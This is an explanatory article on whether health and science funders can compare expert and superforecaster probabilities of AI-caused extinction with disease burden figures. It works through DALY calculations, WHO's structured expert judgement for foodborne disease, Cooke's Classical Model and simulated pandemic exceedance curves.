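# Can health and science funders count subjective forecasts of AI catastrophe alongside disease burden?

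## Disease burden, subjective probability and the funding question

Disease burden is the amount of death and ill health that a cause produces in a population over a set period, usually a year. Health ministries, charities and research agencies use estimates of it to compare very different problems, such as malaria and depression, and to check whether their money goes where the harm is. The estimates come from death registers, surveys, disease registries and statistical models, so they include only causes that have already killed or sickened people.

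Some AI researchers believe that their technology could one day kill a large share of humanity. Nobody has died in such an event, so epidemiologists have no deaths to count. There are only forecasts, in which specialists and practised forecasters state as a percentage how likely they think the catastrophe is. Multiplying that percentage by the number of people who would die gives a number of expected deaths, which looks much like a disease burden figure. Research funders disagree about whether to treat it as one.

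### Measuring burden

The simplest burden figure is a number of deaths. It gives the death of a four-year-old the same weight as the death of an 84-year-old, and it leaves out conditions that people live with for decades. Epidemiologists therefore prefer the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one year of healthy life lost. The GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, add up two quantities to get it:

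- *Years of life lost* (YLL): the number of deaths at each age, multiplied by the standard life expectancy at that age, meaning the further years a person could have hoped to live.
- *Years lived with disability* (YLD): the number of people who have the condition, multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

In an invented town, a disease kills two people in a year, one aged 5 and one aged 60. If the standard table gives 85 further years at age 5 and 30 at age 60, the deaths add up to 115 years of life lost. Another 50 people live with the disease all year, and its disability weight is 0.2, which adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 years lived with disability. The total burden is 125 DALYs, and the child's death makes up more than two-thirds of it. The GBD collaborators estimate that the whole world had 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, of which ischaemic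 heart disease accounted for 193 million.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of medical research, has used these figures to examine its own spending. *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, by NIH officials Wolinetz and Rockey, describes an analysis that compares NIH funding levels with deaths and DALYs, both in the United States and worldwide. The analysis shows which diseases get little money for the harm they do. But Wolinetz and Rockey did not want burden alone to determine the budget. Rare diseases affect few people, and basic research in a field such as genetics is hard to assign to any one disease. Some fields are also more ready for progress than others, so the same sum can produce very different amounts of knowledge.

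Another reason they gave, that current burden may not predict future burden, bears directly on AI. Their example was an Ebola epidemic that could have done far more damage if nobody had contained it. So a major health funder already gives some weight to harm that has not happened. But Ebola had killed people before, so epidemiologists had past cases to base their estimates on.

A disease's burden also doesn't determine how much good funding can do. According to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) credits measles vaccination with saving more than 60 million lives since 2000, and it estimates that 72,000 people died of measles in 2025. Deaths are low because the spending works, and they would probably rise again if a funder took the low figure as a reason to stop vaccinating. A low forecast of AI catastrophe is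 ambiguous in the same way, because the forecaster may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard on prevention.

### Probabilities with and without a record

"Probability" has two meanings in this debate, and the first is frequency. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of the AI forecasts, illustrates this meaning with car insurance. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and then narrows the group by age or type of car. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates the probability of a new one. If 40 out of 1,000 such drivers crashed last year, the insurer starts from 4%. The insurer still has to choose the class, and the critics suggest that a different choice might shift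 the estimate by about 20%, a difference the company can tolerate.

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not frequency data exist. Someone who gives an event a probability of 3% should have no preference between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball, without looking, from an urn where 3 of the 100 balls are red. If a person makes many such forecasts about events that soon resolve, other people can check whether about 3% of the events they put at 3% happened. Superforecasters are people who have passed this kind of test, with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments.

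There is no sharp line between the two, and the critics accept that. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. The critics find nothing comparable for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but in the critics' view none of these bears on whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. That leaves a guess "based on the forecaster's judgment". The critics accept in principle that a one-off event can be given a probability, but they consider these particular numbers unreliable and unjustified, so the dispute is more about evidence than about what probability means.

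It also matters which event a forecast is about. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity, and extinction is the extreme case. Ezra Karger, who helped run the best-known forecasting exercise on the subject, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team asked about the two separately and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasts of catastrophe should therefore be higher than forecasts of extinction, and anyone who quotes one as the other will give a badly wrong figure.

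### From a percentage to deaths per year

That exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute count 169 forecasters, some of them specialists in the risks concerned and the rest superforecasters. The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

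To compare these forecasts with a disease, we can multiply each probability by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% gives 30.4 million expected deaths, and the experts' median of 3% gives 240 million. Expected deaths are an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so the first figure is not a prediction that 30.4 million people will die. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the totals come to about 390,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year.

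WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. A funder who accepts the median superforecaster's forecast would rank malaria above AI extinction, while one who accepts the median AI expert's would rank AI extinction higher, by a factor of five. The ranking reverses at an extinction probability of about 0.6%, and the quartiles reported in the critics' essay show that forecasts within each group also fall on both sides of that threshold.

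| Forecast of AI extinction by 2100 | Probability | Expected deaths per year | Against malaria (610,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | about 256,000 | lower |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | about 390,000 | lower |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | about 1.0 million | higher |
| AI experts, median | 3% | about 3.1 million | higher |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | about 12.3 million | higher |

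A quarter of the AI experts gave forecasts that rank malaria above AI catastrophe, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave forecasts that rank it below. The superforecasters' lowest quartile is missing from the table because the published graph does not distinguish it from zero. The comparison with measles is less sensitive to the choice of forecast. Its 72,000 deaths fall below both groups' medians, and a forecaster would have to give a probability under about 0.07% for measles to rank higher. But funders have little reason to expect more discussion to settle the malaria comparison. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side's views.

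The calculation is an illustration and would be a poor basis for a budget as it stands. It spreads the risk evenly over 78 years, although extinction would either kill nearly everyone at once or not happen at all. The average overstates the risk for this decade if most of the danger lies in the second half of the century, and understates it if most lies in the next few years. The calculation also holds the population at 8 billion and leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, such as one that kills a billion people. The forecasts are old by the standards of the field, since the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT.

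The 8 billion figure also reflects a choice to count only the people alive at one time, which gives no value to the generations that extinction would prevent. Some people think those generations matter enormously, and if a funder includes them, almost any probability above zero will outweigh every disease on the list. The critics liken this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should govern what one does. Leaving future people out keeps the comparison consistent with burden figures, which describe harm to a population in a given year.

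Converting to DALYs would change the figures but not their order. About 74% of the people who die of malaria are children under five, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa*, and each of them loses more years of life than an average member of the world's population would. Malaria would therefore exceed the superforecasters' median by a wider margin. It would still fall below the experts' median, because the difference in ages is too small to offset a fivefold gap in deaths.

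### What admitting a forecast could mean

People who argue over whether funders should "count" these forecasts often have in mind different procedures, which have very different requirements for the forecast probabilities.

A funder could list AI extinction in the same table as disease burden, with its expected deaths or DALYs, and use that table to allocate money. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does something close to this for biology. It treats the 2022 tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes and uses the forecasts to estimate the value of science, while warning that they may not be correct and that experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. This approach applies the same calculation to every harm, so nobody can ignore a large one because it is unfamiliar. The drawback is that the ranking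 becomes as uncertain as its least certain entry. To rank AI extinction above or below malaria, a funder has to know whether the true probability is above or below 0.6%, and the two medians fall on opposite sides of that figure.

A funder could instead report the forecast separately from the disease table, with the full range of opinion and the forecasters' reasons, and let decision-makers use their judgement to divide the budget between the two. NIH already does something like this when it funds basic research and rare diseases on grounds other than burden. The decision then doesn't have to depend on a single probability, and readers can see that the disease figure is based on death records and the forecast on opinion. But dividing the budget by judgement still implies an exchange rate between disease burden and forecast risk. A funder who gives a tenth of the money to AI risk has implicitly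 put a weight on the forecasts.

The most modest option is to treat the forecast only as a reason to fund research that would produce better evidence. The forecast then needs to be high enough, and uncertain enough, to make learning more worth the price. Even the two critics leave room for something similar. They want governments to adopt policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and to change how they make policy so that it responds faster to new evidence. They also see value in forecasts of nearer, more checkable things, such as AI's effects on the labour market. This option's weakness is that it assumes the research can produce better evidence. The funder would not get what it paid for if no study done this decade could move an honest forecaster from 3% to 0.3%.

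### Reliability and authority

The question whether these forecasts are a *legitimate* input to funding has two parts, which people tend to run together.

One part of the question is whether the forecasts are reliable enough to use. Opponents of the forecasts are not the only people who doubt this. Before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock later helped run the tournament.

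The other part is about whether a public body has the authority to act on the number. The critics' argument here would still apply if the forecasts improved somewhat. They argue that a government acting on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, and that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think the duty to explain grows with how much a policy burdens people and how unevenly it does so. Their main example is a restriction on the open release of AI models. A research grant is a milder use of power because it doesn't forbid anyone from doing anything, though it does spend taxpayers' money that could have funded another project.

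Whether a forecast is reliable and whether a funder may act on it are separate questions. A forecast might be as good as forecasts get and still concern a danger that a legislature has not told its health agency to spend money on. A legislature might also tell an agency to prepare for a danger that nobody can quantify, and the agency would then be entitled to act on a poor estimate. The type of funder also matters. The critics limit their objection to public policy and say that such forecasts may well help companies and other private decision-makers. A private foundation that gives away its own money would still have to ask whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth, but it would not owe the public the same explanation for its choice.

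## What a disease burden figure is made of

Every disease burden figure starts from people who really died or fell ill. But no register lists the world's DALYs, so epidemiologists estimate them through a long series of corrections, models and value judgements. Like forecasts of AI catastrophe, some official figures also draw on subjective probabilities, which epidemiologists get by asking experts.

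### From death certificates to DALYs

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) estimate of 193 million DALYs from ischaemic heart disease in 2023 is a good figure to trace, because doctors know the disease well and it kills people in every country.

A disease burden figure begins with deaths. Where vital registration is complete, a doctor certifies the cause of each death and a government office records it. Elsewhere, many people die at home without seeing a doctor. Fieldworkers can then carry out a verbal autopsy, in which they interview the family about the symptoms before the death, and a doctor or a computer program infers the likely cause. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of evidence with surveys, censuses, cancer registries and other records, 55,761 sources in all. Most of the data added in the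 latest round came from registration, which supplied 312 country-years (one country's records for one year), compared with 51 from verbal autopsy.

Even an honest death certificate may not give the underlying cause of death. A doctor may write "heart failure", for example, without recording whether a blocked artery, a damaged valve or years of high blood pressure led to it. Epidemiologists have to reassign such deaths to a probable underlying cause, using proportions that are themselves estimates. New diseases add to the problem, and Naghavi and colleagues had to correct for misclassified COVID-19 deaths.

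The GBD study gives a figure for each of 204 countries in every year from 1990 to 2023, including years for which a country has no usable records. For most causes of death, the researchers fill these gaps with the Cause of Death Ensemble model (CODEm). They fit many statistical models that relate recorded death rates to covariates, which are background facts, such as income or smoking, available for nearly every country. They then combine the models that predict best. Where a country's records are thin, its estimate depends heavily on data from its neighbours and on the covariates. Its figure for heart disease deaths, for example, is a prediction of what a good death register would have recorded.

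Counting the people who live with the disease takes a separate calculation. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* draws on more than 120,000 sources, which rarely measure the same thing in the same way. If two studies define a disease differently, the GBD collaborators pair estimates that use each definition for the same age group, sex, place and year, and use the difference as a correction. If a study gives one figure for a wide age range, they split it using an age pattern from other studies. Hospital records count some patients twice and miss people who never reach a hospital, so the collaborators adjust for readmissions, outpatient care and how easily people in each country can get treatment. They then use regression models to smooth the data and estimate prevalence for every country and year.

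These choices change from round to round. The collaborators used to model ischaemic heart disease partly from non-specific chest pain, but modelled it directly in the 2023 round.

The disability weights that turn prevalence into years lived with disability come from surveys in which people read short descriptions of two patients and say which one is healthier. No laboratory measurement could show that a weight should be 0.3 instead of 0.2. In the invented town from earlier, that change would raise the burden only from 125 to 130 DALYs, because most of the burden came from deaths. For depression, where nearly all the burden comes from living with the illness, raising the weight by half raises the burden by about half.

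Many patients have more than one condition, and adding the weights could rate someone as worse off than dead. The collaborators instead multiply the fractions of health that each condition leaves. Someone with two conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3 keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health, so the combined weight is 0.44 rather than 0.5.

### What the uncertainty interval covers

The GBD collaborators run the calculation 250 times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. They publish the average result and an interval that leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results. For ischaemic heart disease, the interval runs from 176 to 209 million DALYs. For diabetes, it runs from 75.2 to 107 million, with an average of 90.2 million. The previous round used 500 draws, but the collaborators halved the number to save computing time after finding in simulations that this barely changed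 the results.

An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty that researchers decide to include. When the collaborators estimate how strongly a risk factor raises the chance of a disease, they normally widen the interval to allow for unexplained disagreement between studies. They made an exception for tobacco because the wide intervals in the previous round had raised concerns about how people would interpret them for policy. That may be sensible, but a reader can't tell from the narrow tobacco interval alone that it leaves out this disagreement.

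Disclosure is the main protection against hidden choices. The GBD collaborators follow the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), a checklist for reporting data sources, methods and uncertainty. They also publish their statistical code and a searchable list of sources, so critics can find an assumption they object to and work out how much the estimates depend on it. But GATHER covers only reporting, so a team can meet every item and still have a poor model.

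Estimates of foodborne disease show how much a respected figure can change. In 2015 WHO attributed 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths a year to 31 hazards in food, according to George Washington University's *The New Global Burden of Foodborne Disease Estimates* (2026). WHO's *Unsafe food causes 866 million illnesses and 1.5 million deaths annually* (2026) reports more than three times as many deaths. CIDRAP's *WHO attributes 866 million yearly illnesses, 1.5 million deaths around the world* reports that WHO believes the total burden has fallen since 2000, so most of the increase probably comes from new methods and data and from a longer list of 42 hazards.

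A revision of that size changes the comparison with AI. The median superforecaster's figure of 390,000 expected deaths a year from AI is about equal to the 2015 estimate for foodborne disease, but the 2026 estimate is nearly four times as large.

### Expert judgement in WHO's foodborne estimates

Foodborne disease is also the clearest case of subjective probability in an official burden figure. *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, can reach people through undercooked chicken, contaminated water or farm animals. A laboratory test can find the bacterium in a patient without showing how it got there. According to George Washington University, this difficulty is why global burden estimates left out foodborne disease until 2015.

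WHO estimates the whole burden of each hazard and then multiplies it by the share that food causes. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden of 42 foodborne infectious and chemical hazards* takes its data on cases and deaths from a series of systematic reviews. For many hazards, the share caused by food comes from structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability statements.

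Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, ran this procedure for 40 hazards in 17 subregions (groups of countries). They asked experts what percentage of infections in a subregion came through food, water, soil, contact with animals, contact with people, or some other route. The experts then divided the food share among 14 kinds of food, such as poultry, eggs and shellfish.

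Each answer consisted of a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 40%, 60% and 75% believes there is a 5% chance that the true share is below 40%, an even chance that it is below 60%, and a 5% chance that it is above 75%. These probabilities are subjective in the same sense as a forecast of human extinction from AI.

The answers directly affect the burden figure. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) puts the foodborne share of *Campylobacter* infections at between 45% and 71%, depending on the subregion. If 1,000 people die of *Campylobacter*, that range gives between 450 and 710 foodborne deaths.

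Finding enough experts was hard. WHO's open call drew more than 850 people, and the study team eventually contacted 379 experts and used answers from 160. The team excluded anyone employed in industry and scored candidates on their degrees, experience and publications. The published list of experts includes several of the study's own authors, whereas the 2015 study had barred members of the task force that ran it from serving as experts.

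Nane and colleagues wanted at least four experts on each panel, meaning each combination of a hazard and a subregion. Only 213 of the 632 panels, about a third, had enough experts of their own. For another 56%, they merged answers from elsewhere in the same WHO region. For about 10%, they used answers from economically similar subregions in other parts of the world, and for two panels they pooled every answer they had. Because merged panels share their results, there are only 505 distinct panels, and 150 of those had exactly four experts.

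The shortage was worst in many of the places with the most disease. Africa and South-East Asia account for nearly three-quarters of foodborne illnesses and 60% of the deaths, according to CIDRAP, but experts gave the most answers for the richer parts of Europe and the Americas. For *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, the team collected ten assessments for the subregion that includes the United States and Canada, and six for the three African subregions combined. The merging also tended to pull a poor subregion's estimate towards a richer neighbour's. CODEm does something similar when a country has few death records, but here the borrowed material is expert opinion.

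The two papers on the 2026 study give different totals. Nane and colleagues report everything the team collected, which covers 160 experts and 40 hazards. Pires and colleagues report 146 experts and only the 29 hazards for which WHO needed the shares in its burden calculations. The missing 14 experts probably assessed only the other 11 hazards, although reviewers also removed some outlying answers, which could account for a few of them.

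That review also relied on judgement. WHO's task forces looked at the preliminary results for the 29 hazards and flagged estimates that seemed too high or too low, or that conflicted with empirical data. The study team then asked the experts concerned whether they wanted to change their answers, and some refused. A task force had assumed that all infections with *Listeria* and the bacteria that cause bovine tuberculosis come from food, but some experts disagreed on both. The task force accepted the experts' reasons for bovine tuberculosis and rejected them for *Listeria*.

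### Cooke's Classical Model

WHO's study tested the experts' reliability using the Classical Model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. It weights experts by their performance on calibration questions, which are questions the analysts know the answers to but the experts don't.

The 2026 team wrote 41 of these questions, and each combination of hazard and subregion had 13 of them. One question asked what percentage of foodborne outbreaks in China between 2010 and 2020 involved meat. Another asked for the highest cholera fatality rate in any African Union country in 2023. As with the real questions, experts gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

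Those three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall at or below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile. The analysts count how many of the 13 true values fell in each bin and compare the shares with these percentages.

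Suppose that an expert's counts are 3, 4, 3 and 3:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share (p) | Expected number | Actual number | Actual share (s) | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.353 |
| From there to the median | 0.45 | 5.85 | 4 | 0.308 | −0.117 |
| From the median to the 95th percentile | 0.45 | 5.85 | 3 | 0.231 | −0.154 |
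| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.353 |

The last column adds up to about 0.435. This sum is the relative information of the actual shares with respect to the expected ones, which is zero when they match exactly and grows as they differ more. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions (2 × 13 = 26) gives a test statistic of about 11.3.

If the expert's probabilities were accurate and the questions independent, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value of 11.3 or more about 1% of the time. That p-value, 0.01, is the expert's statistical accuracy score. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the answers fit the expert's probabilities better.

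Readers can see what went wrong from the counts, but not from the score alone. Six of the 13 true values fell outside intervals that should have missed only one or two, so this expert is overconfident. An expert with counts of 1, 6, 5 and 1 would have a statistic of about 0.46 and a score of about 0.93.

With 13 questions, the test is much better at detecting intervals that are too narrow than ones that are too wide. An expert whose intervals never miss, with counts of 0, 7, 6 and 0, still scores about 0.42. Anyone could avoid misses by giving absurdly wide intervals, which would be useless to WHO. The Classical Model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow distributions.

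To calculate the information score, the analysts first set a range for each question. The range covers all the experts' percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends slightly beyond them at both ends. The analysts then measure how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a background one, usually a flat distribution over that range. For a question with a range of 0 to 100 and a flat background, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 give a score of 0.55. Halving the width of that interval, with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.15.

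An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the average information score. The overconfident expert, with an accuracy of 0.01, would get a weight of 0.0115 if their information score were 1.15. The expert with an accuracy of 0.93 and an information score of 0.55 gets about 0.51, which is 98% of the total if they are the only two on the panel. Accuracy affects the weight much more than information does because it can vary by many orders of magnitude while information changes slowly, so an expert can't gain much by pretending to be more certain.

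Finally, the analysts combine the experts' distributions into a weighted average. They can also give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, which they set where the combined distribution performs best on the calibration questions. In a variant called item weights, an expert gets more weight on questions where they gave a narrower interval. Nane and colleagues compared five schemes, including equal weights, and used the best-scoring one for each panel. Schemes tied for first place in 109 panels. This can happen when a single expert receives all the weight, in which case the official estimate for a subregion is that one person's opinion.

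### How well the experts scored

Most of the experts did badly. Only 11% of their accuracy scores were above 0.05, the traditional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half were at or below 0.001 and about three-quarters were at or below 0.01, so the overconfident expert in the worked example would have outscored most of the real ones. Nane and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which 26% of experts scored above 0.05.

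These results were better than in 2015, when only 6% scored above 0.05. The average score rose from about 0.003 to about 0.03, and the team credits much of the improvement to training. The training consisted of short videos and practice questions, with feedback on how often the experts' intervals contained the right answer. Experts who watched the videos and answered the questions averaged 0.042, compared with 0.015 for those who only watched. But the experts chose how much training to do, and the more careful ones may have done more. The calibration questions had also changed since 2015. So training probably helped, but the study can't show by how much.

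Combining the experts helped far more. With equal weights, the average panel had an accuracy of 0.41, and only 8% of panels scored 0.05 or lower. Overconfident people tend to be wrong in different directions, so an average of their distributions is wider than most of the individual distributions and contains the true value more often.

The case for optimised item weights is weaker. Their average accuracy was slightly lower than that of equal weights (0.35 against 0.41), but they produced narrower intervals. When the team multiplied accuracy by information, the optimised weights matched or beat equal weights in 69% of panels. This comparison favours the optimised weights, because the team tested them on the same calibration questions it had used to set them. The team used 13 questions and sometimes only four experts, so part of the advantage may also be luck.

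The method failed for one hazard, *Sarcocystis*, a parasite found in raw meat. The team had only six assessments, and the experts' average accuracy was below 0.00001. Equal weighting raised it to just 0.002. The team concludes that these results are not statistically reliable, and points out that validation is meaningful only if it can fail, which is a fair argument for testing experts.

A harder problem is that the "right" answer to a calibration question could itself be an estimate. One question asked for the death rate from the third most deadly cause of diarrhoea in Africa, and the answer came from the GBD study's estimates. An expert who knew the field well but disagreed with the GBD models would have scored as less accurate on that question. Some other questions had little to do with how people catch diseases, such as one for chemical hazards that asked how much a Dutch laboratory test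 for dioxins costs.

### How far the precedent reaches

A funder that excluded subjective probabilities from burden figures would have to discard much of WHO's work on foodborne disease. Pires and colleagues defend expert judgement as a feasible way to produce evidence while data gaps persist, and a supporter of AI forecasts could make the same argument.

The *Campylobacter* experts, however, were dividing up illness that doctors already know occurs. The number of cases and deaths came from other sources, so their answers could not add deaths to that total, and the foodborne share could not exceed 100%. Forecasters of AI extinction have no such total to divide and have to estimate the probability that anyone will die at all. Among AI experts, the 75th percentile estimate of that probability is 48 times the 25th.

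The foodborne experts also took their test in their own field. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, wrote calibration questions about diet, sanitation, child mortality and disease surveillance, because a person's ability to judge uncertainty may vary from one subject to another. Some of the questions were real forecasts, including one about a European *Campylobacter* infection rate that the authorities had not yet published. The 2026 team used only questions whose answers were already known, which they accept is less than ideal. AI forecasters can take tests on nearer events, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes from which to write equivalent questions.

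Estimates of foodborne shares can also improve as new data come in. Researchers can trace outbreaks or compare bacterial strains from patients with those from chickens and cattle. WHO's task forces had enough evidence of this kind to challenge some of the experts' estimates.

The reply is convincing about the size of the error, but it doesn't show that burden figures are counts rather than guesses. WHO published figures that depend on experts' probabilities, after most of those experts had scored poorly in tests. The figures are defensible because the experts worked within a known total, the team tested them and published the results, and pooling their answers removed much of their overconfidence. A funder could ask the same of an AI forecast, which would fall short mainly for lack of a known total and of test questions from the same field.

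The foodborne results should also make a funder more cautious about individual AI experts' forecasts. The foodborne experts specialized in a subject with decades of data, and most had some training in stating uncertainty, yet their intervals were usually much too narrow. Without a test, there is no obvious reason to expect people forecasting an unprecedented event to do better.

Even a perfect set of calibration questions would need to be far larger than WHO's set of 13. If 13 events each had a 3% chance of happening, the median AI expert's figure, we would expect 0.4 of them to happen. At the median superforecaster's figure of 0.38%, we would expect about 0.05. In both cases the most likely result is that none happen, so the test could hardly distinguish the two groups. With 300 events, the expected numbers would be 9 and about 1, and the difference would start to show.

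## Expected deaths from events too rare to count

Severe pandemics and large asteroid impacts, unlike an AI catastrophe, have happened before. But they are too rare for anyone to estimate their death toll the way epidemiologists estimate that of malaria, which kills people every year. Analysts have still worked out expected deaths per year for severe pandemics, and some compare the result directly with ordinary disease burden.

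### Exceedance curves and average annual loss

Insurers have long had this problem with floods and earthquakes, because last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. They use an exceedance probability curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large in a given year. In public health, the loss is usually measured in deaths, and the average annual loss is the expected number of deaths per year, taking into account every possible size of event and its probability.

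Suppose that a region faces three possible epidemics, and that no more than one of them can strike in any year:

| Epidemic | Deaths | Chance per year | Chance of at least this many deaths | Deaths × chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 10% | 12.5% | 1,000 |
| Medium | 1 million | 2% | 2.5% | 20,000 |
| Severe | 50 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | 250,000 |

The fourth column is the exceedance curve, which we get by adding up the yearly chances from the bottom row upward. The last column adds up to an average annual loss of 271,000 deaths.

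The area under the curve gives the same answer. The chance of reaching a given death toll is 12.5% for tolls up to 10,000, 2.5% from there to 1 million, and 0.5% from there to 50 million, where the curve ends. The area is therefore 10,000 × 0.125 + 990,000 × 0.025 + 49,000,000 × 0.005 = 271,000. It equals the average toll because each additional death raises the average by the chance that the toll gets that high.

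No year in this region has 271,000 deaths, and seven years in eight have none. The severe epidemic makes up only 4% of epidemics but 92% of expected deaths. If its true probability were 0.25% instead of 0.5%, the average annual loss would fall to 146,000, whereas halving the probability of the small epidemic would lower the average by only 500. The average therefore depends mostly on the event that analysts have the fewest chances to observe.

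The yearly figures for expected deaths from AI extinction are also average annual losses. But their curve has only one event, the death of everyone, so there are no smaller events to check it against.

### Simulated pandemics

The easiest way to estimate pandemic risk is to count past pandemics. El Turabi and Saynisch (2016), in *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*, started from the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century and assumed a 3% chance of another in any year. They treated the chance as constant and each year as independent, although they thought the true risk was higher and rising. Even if those assumptions hold, three events in 100 years are statistically compatible with an annual chance anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Three events also provide little evidence about how large pandemics get.

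In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated pandemics to make up for how few have been recorded. The paper is a chapter of *Disease Control Priorities*, a World Bank series on setting priorities in health spending. The model first draws how often a new influenza virus or coronavirus passes from animals to people, and where. It then draws the virus's properties, such as how easily it spreads and what share of infected people it kills, which for influenza ranges from 0.017% to 29%. Finally, it simulates the virus's spread through the world's population, allowing for travel, vaccines and how quickly each country responds. One simulated pandemic starts in Turkey with a virus that kills 4.5% of the people it infects, and ends with 83 million deaths.

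The team repeated this until it had a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year. It then sorted the years from most deaths to fewest to get the exceedance curve. The 1,000th worst year marks the 1% point on the curve and has about 68 million deaths. The average over all the years is 2.5 million deaths, of which influenza accounts for 1.6 million and coronaviruses for 890,000.

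As in the invented region, a few huge events cause most of the deaths. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill an average of 120 people. Outbreaks that each kill more than 50 million people make up only 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of all the deaths.

Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or 40–53% over 25 years if the risk stays constant. They put the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people at 4.2% a year. These annual figures look inconsistent, since countries had reported only about 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022 and a deadlier pandemic should be less likely. The likely explanation is that the team made the comparison with reported COVID-19 deaths using a second catalogue, adjusted downwards for deaths that health systems would miss.

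Madhav and colleagues then compare the 2.5 million with the roughly 2.4 million people who die each year of lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia. They warn that the two averages come from very different patterns of death, but conclude that planning for severe epidemics deserves at least as much effort. The Lancet Commission on Investing in Health drew on the same estimates in *Global health 2050* (2024). So some health economists already compare expected deaths from simulated events with disease burden.

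Their estimate is harder to check than the burden figure. The published intervals on the exceedance curve come from resampling the catalogue, so they reflect only random variation in the simulation and not the chance that the model is wrong. The team gives no interval for the 2.5 million itself, because a narrow one would suggest false precision. In the technical annex to an earlier version of the chapter, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) explain that large epidemics are too rare to show how countries will respond, so the settings for vaccines and containment depend more on expert opinion. Outsiders can't rerun the model with different settings because most of the code is proprietary, whereas the Global Burden of Disease team publishes its code. Six of the seven authors work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, the company that produced the simulations.

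An earlier estimate gives some idea of how much the answer depends on method. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, put expected deaths from influenza pandemics at about 720,000 a year. They fitted a mathematical curve to the death rates in past pandemics and to results from models built for insurers, rather than simulating outbreaks. On that curve, a very large pandemic is only about 2.5 times as likely as one twice its size, so extreme pandemics account for most of the expected deaths here too.

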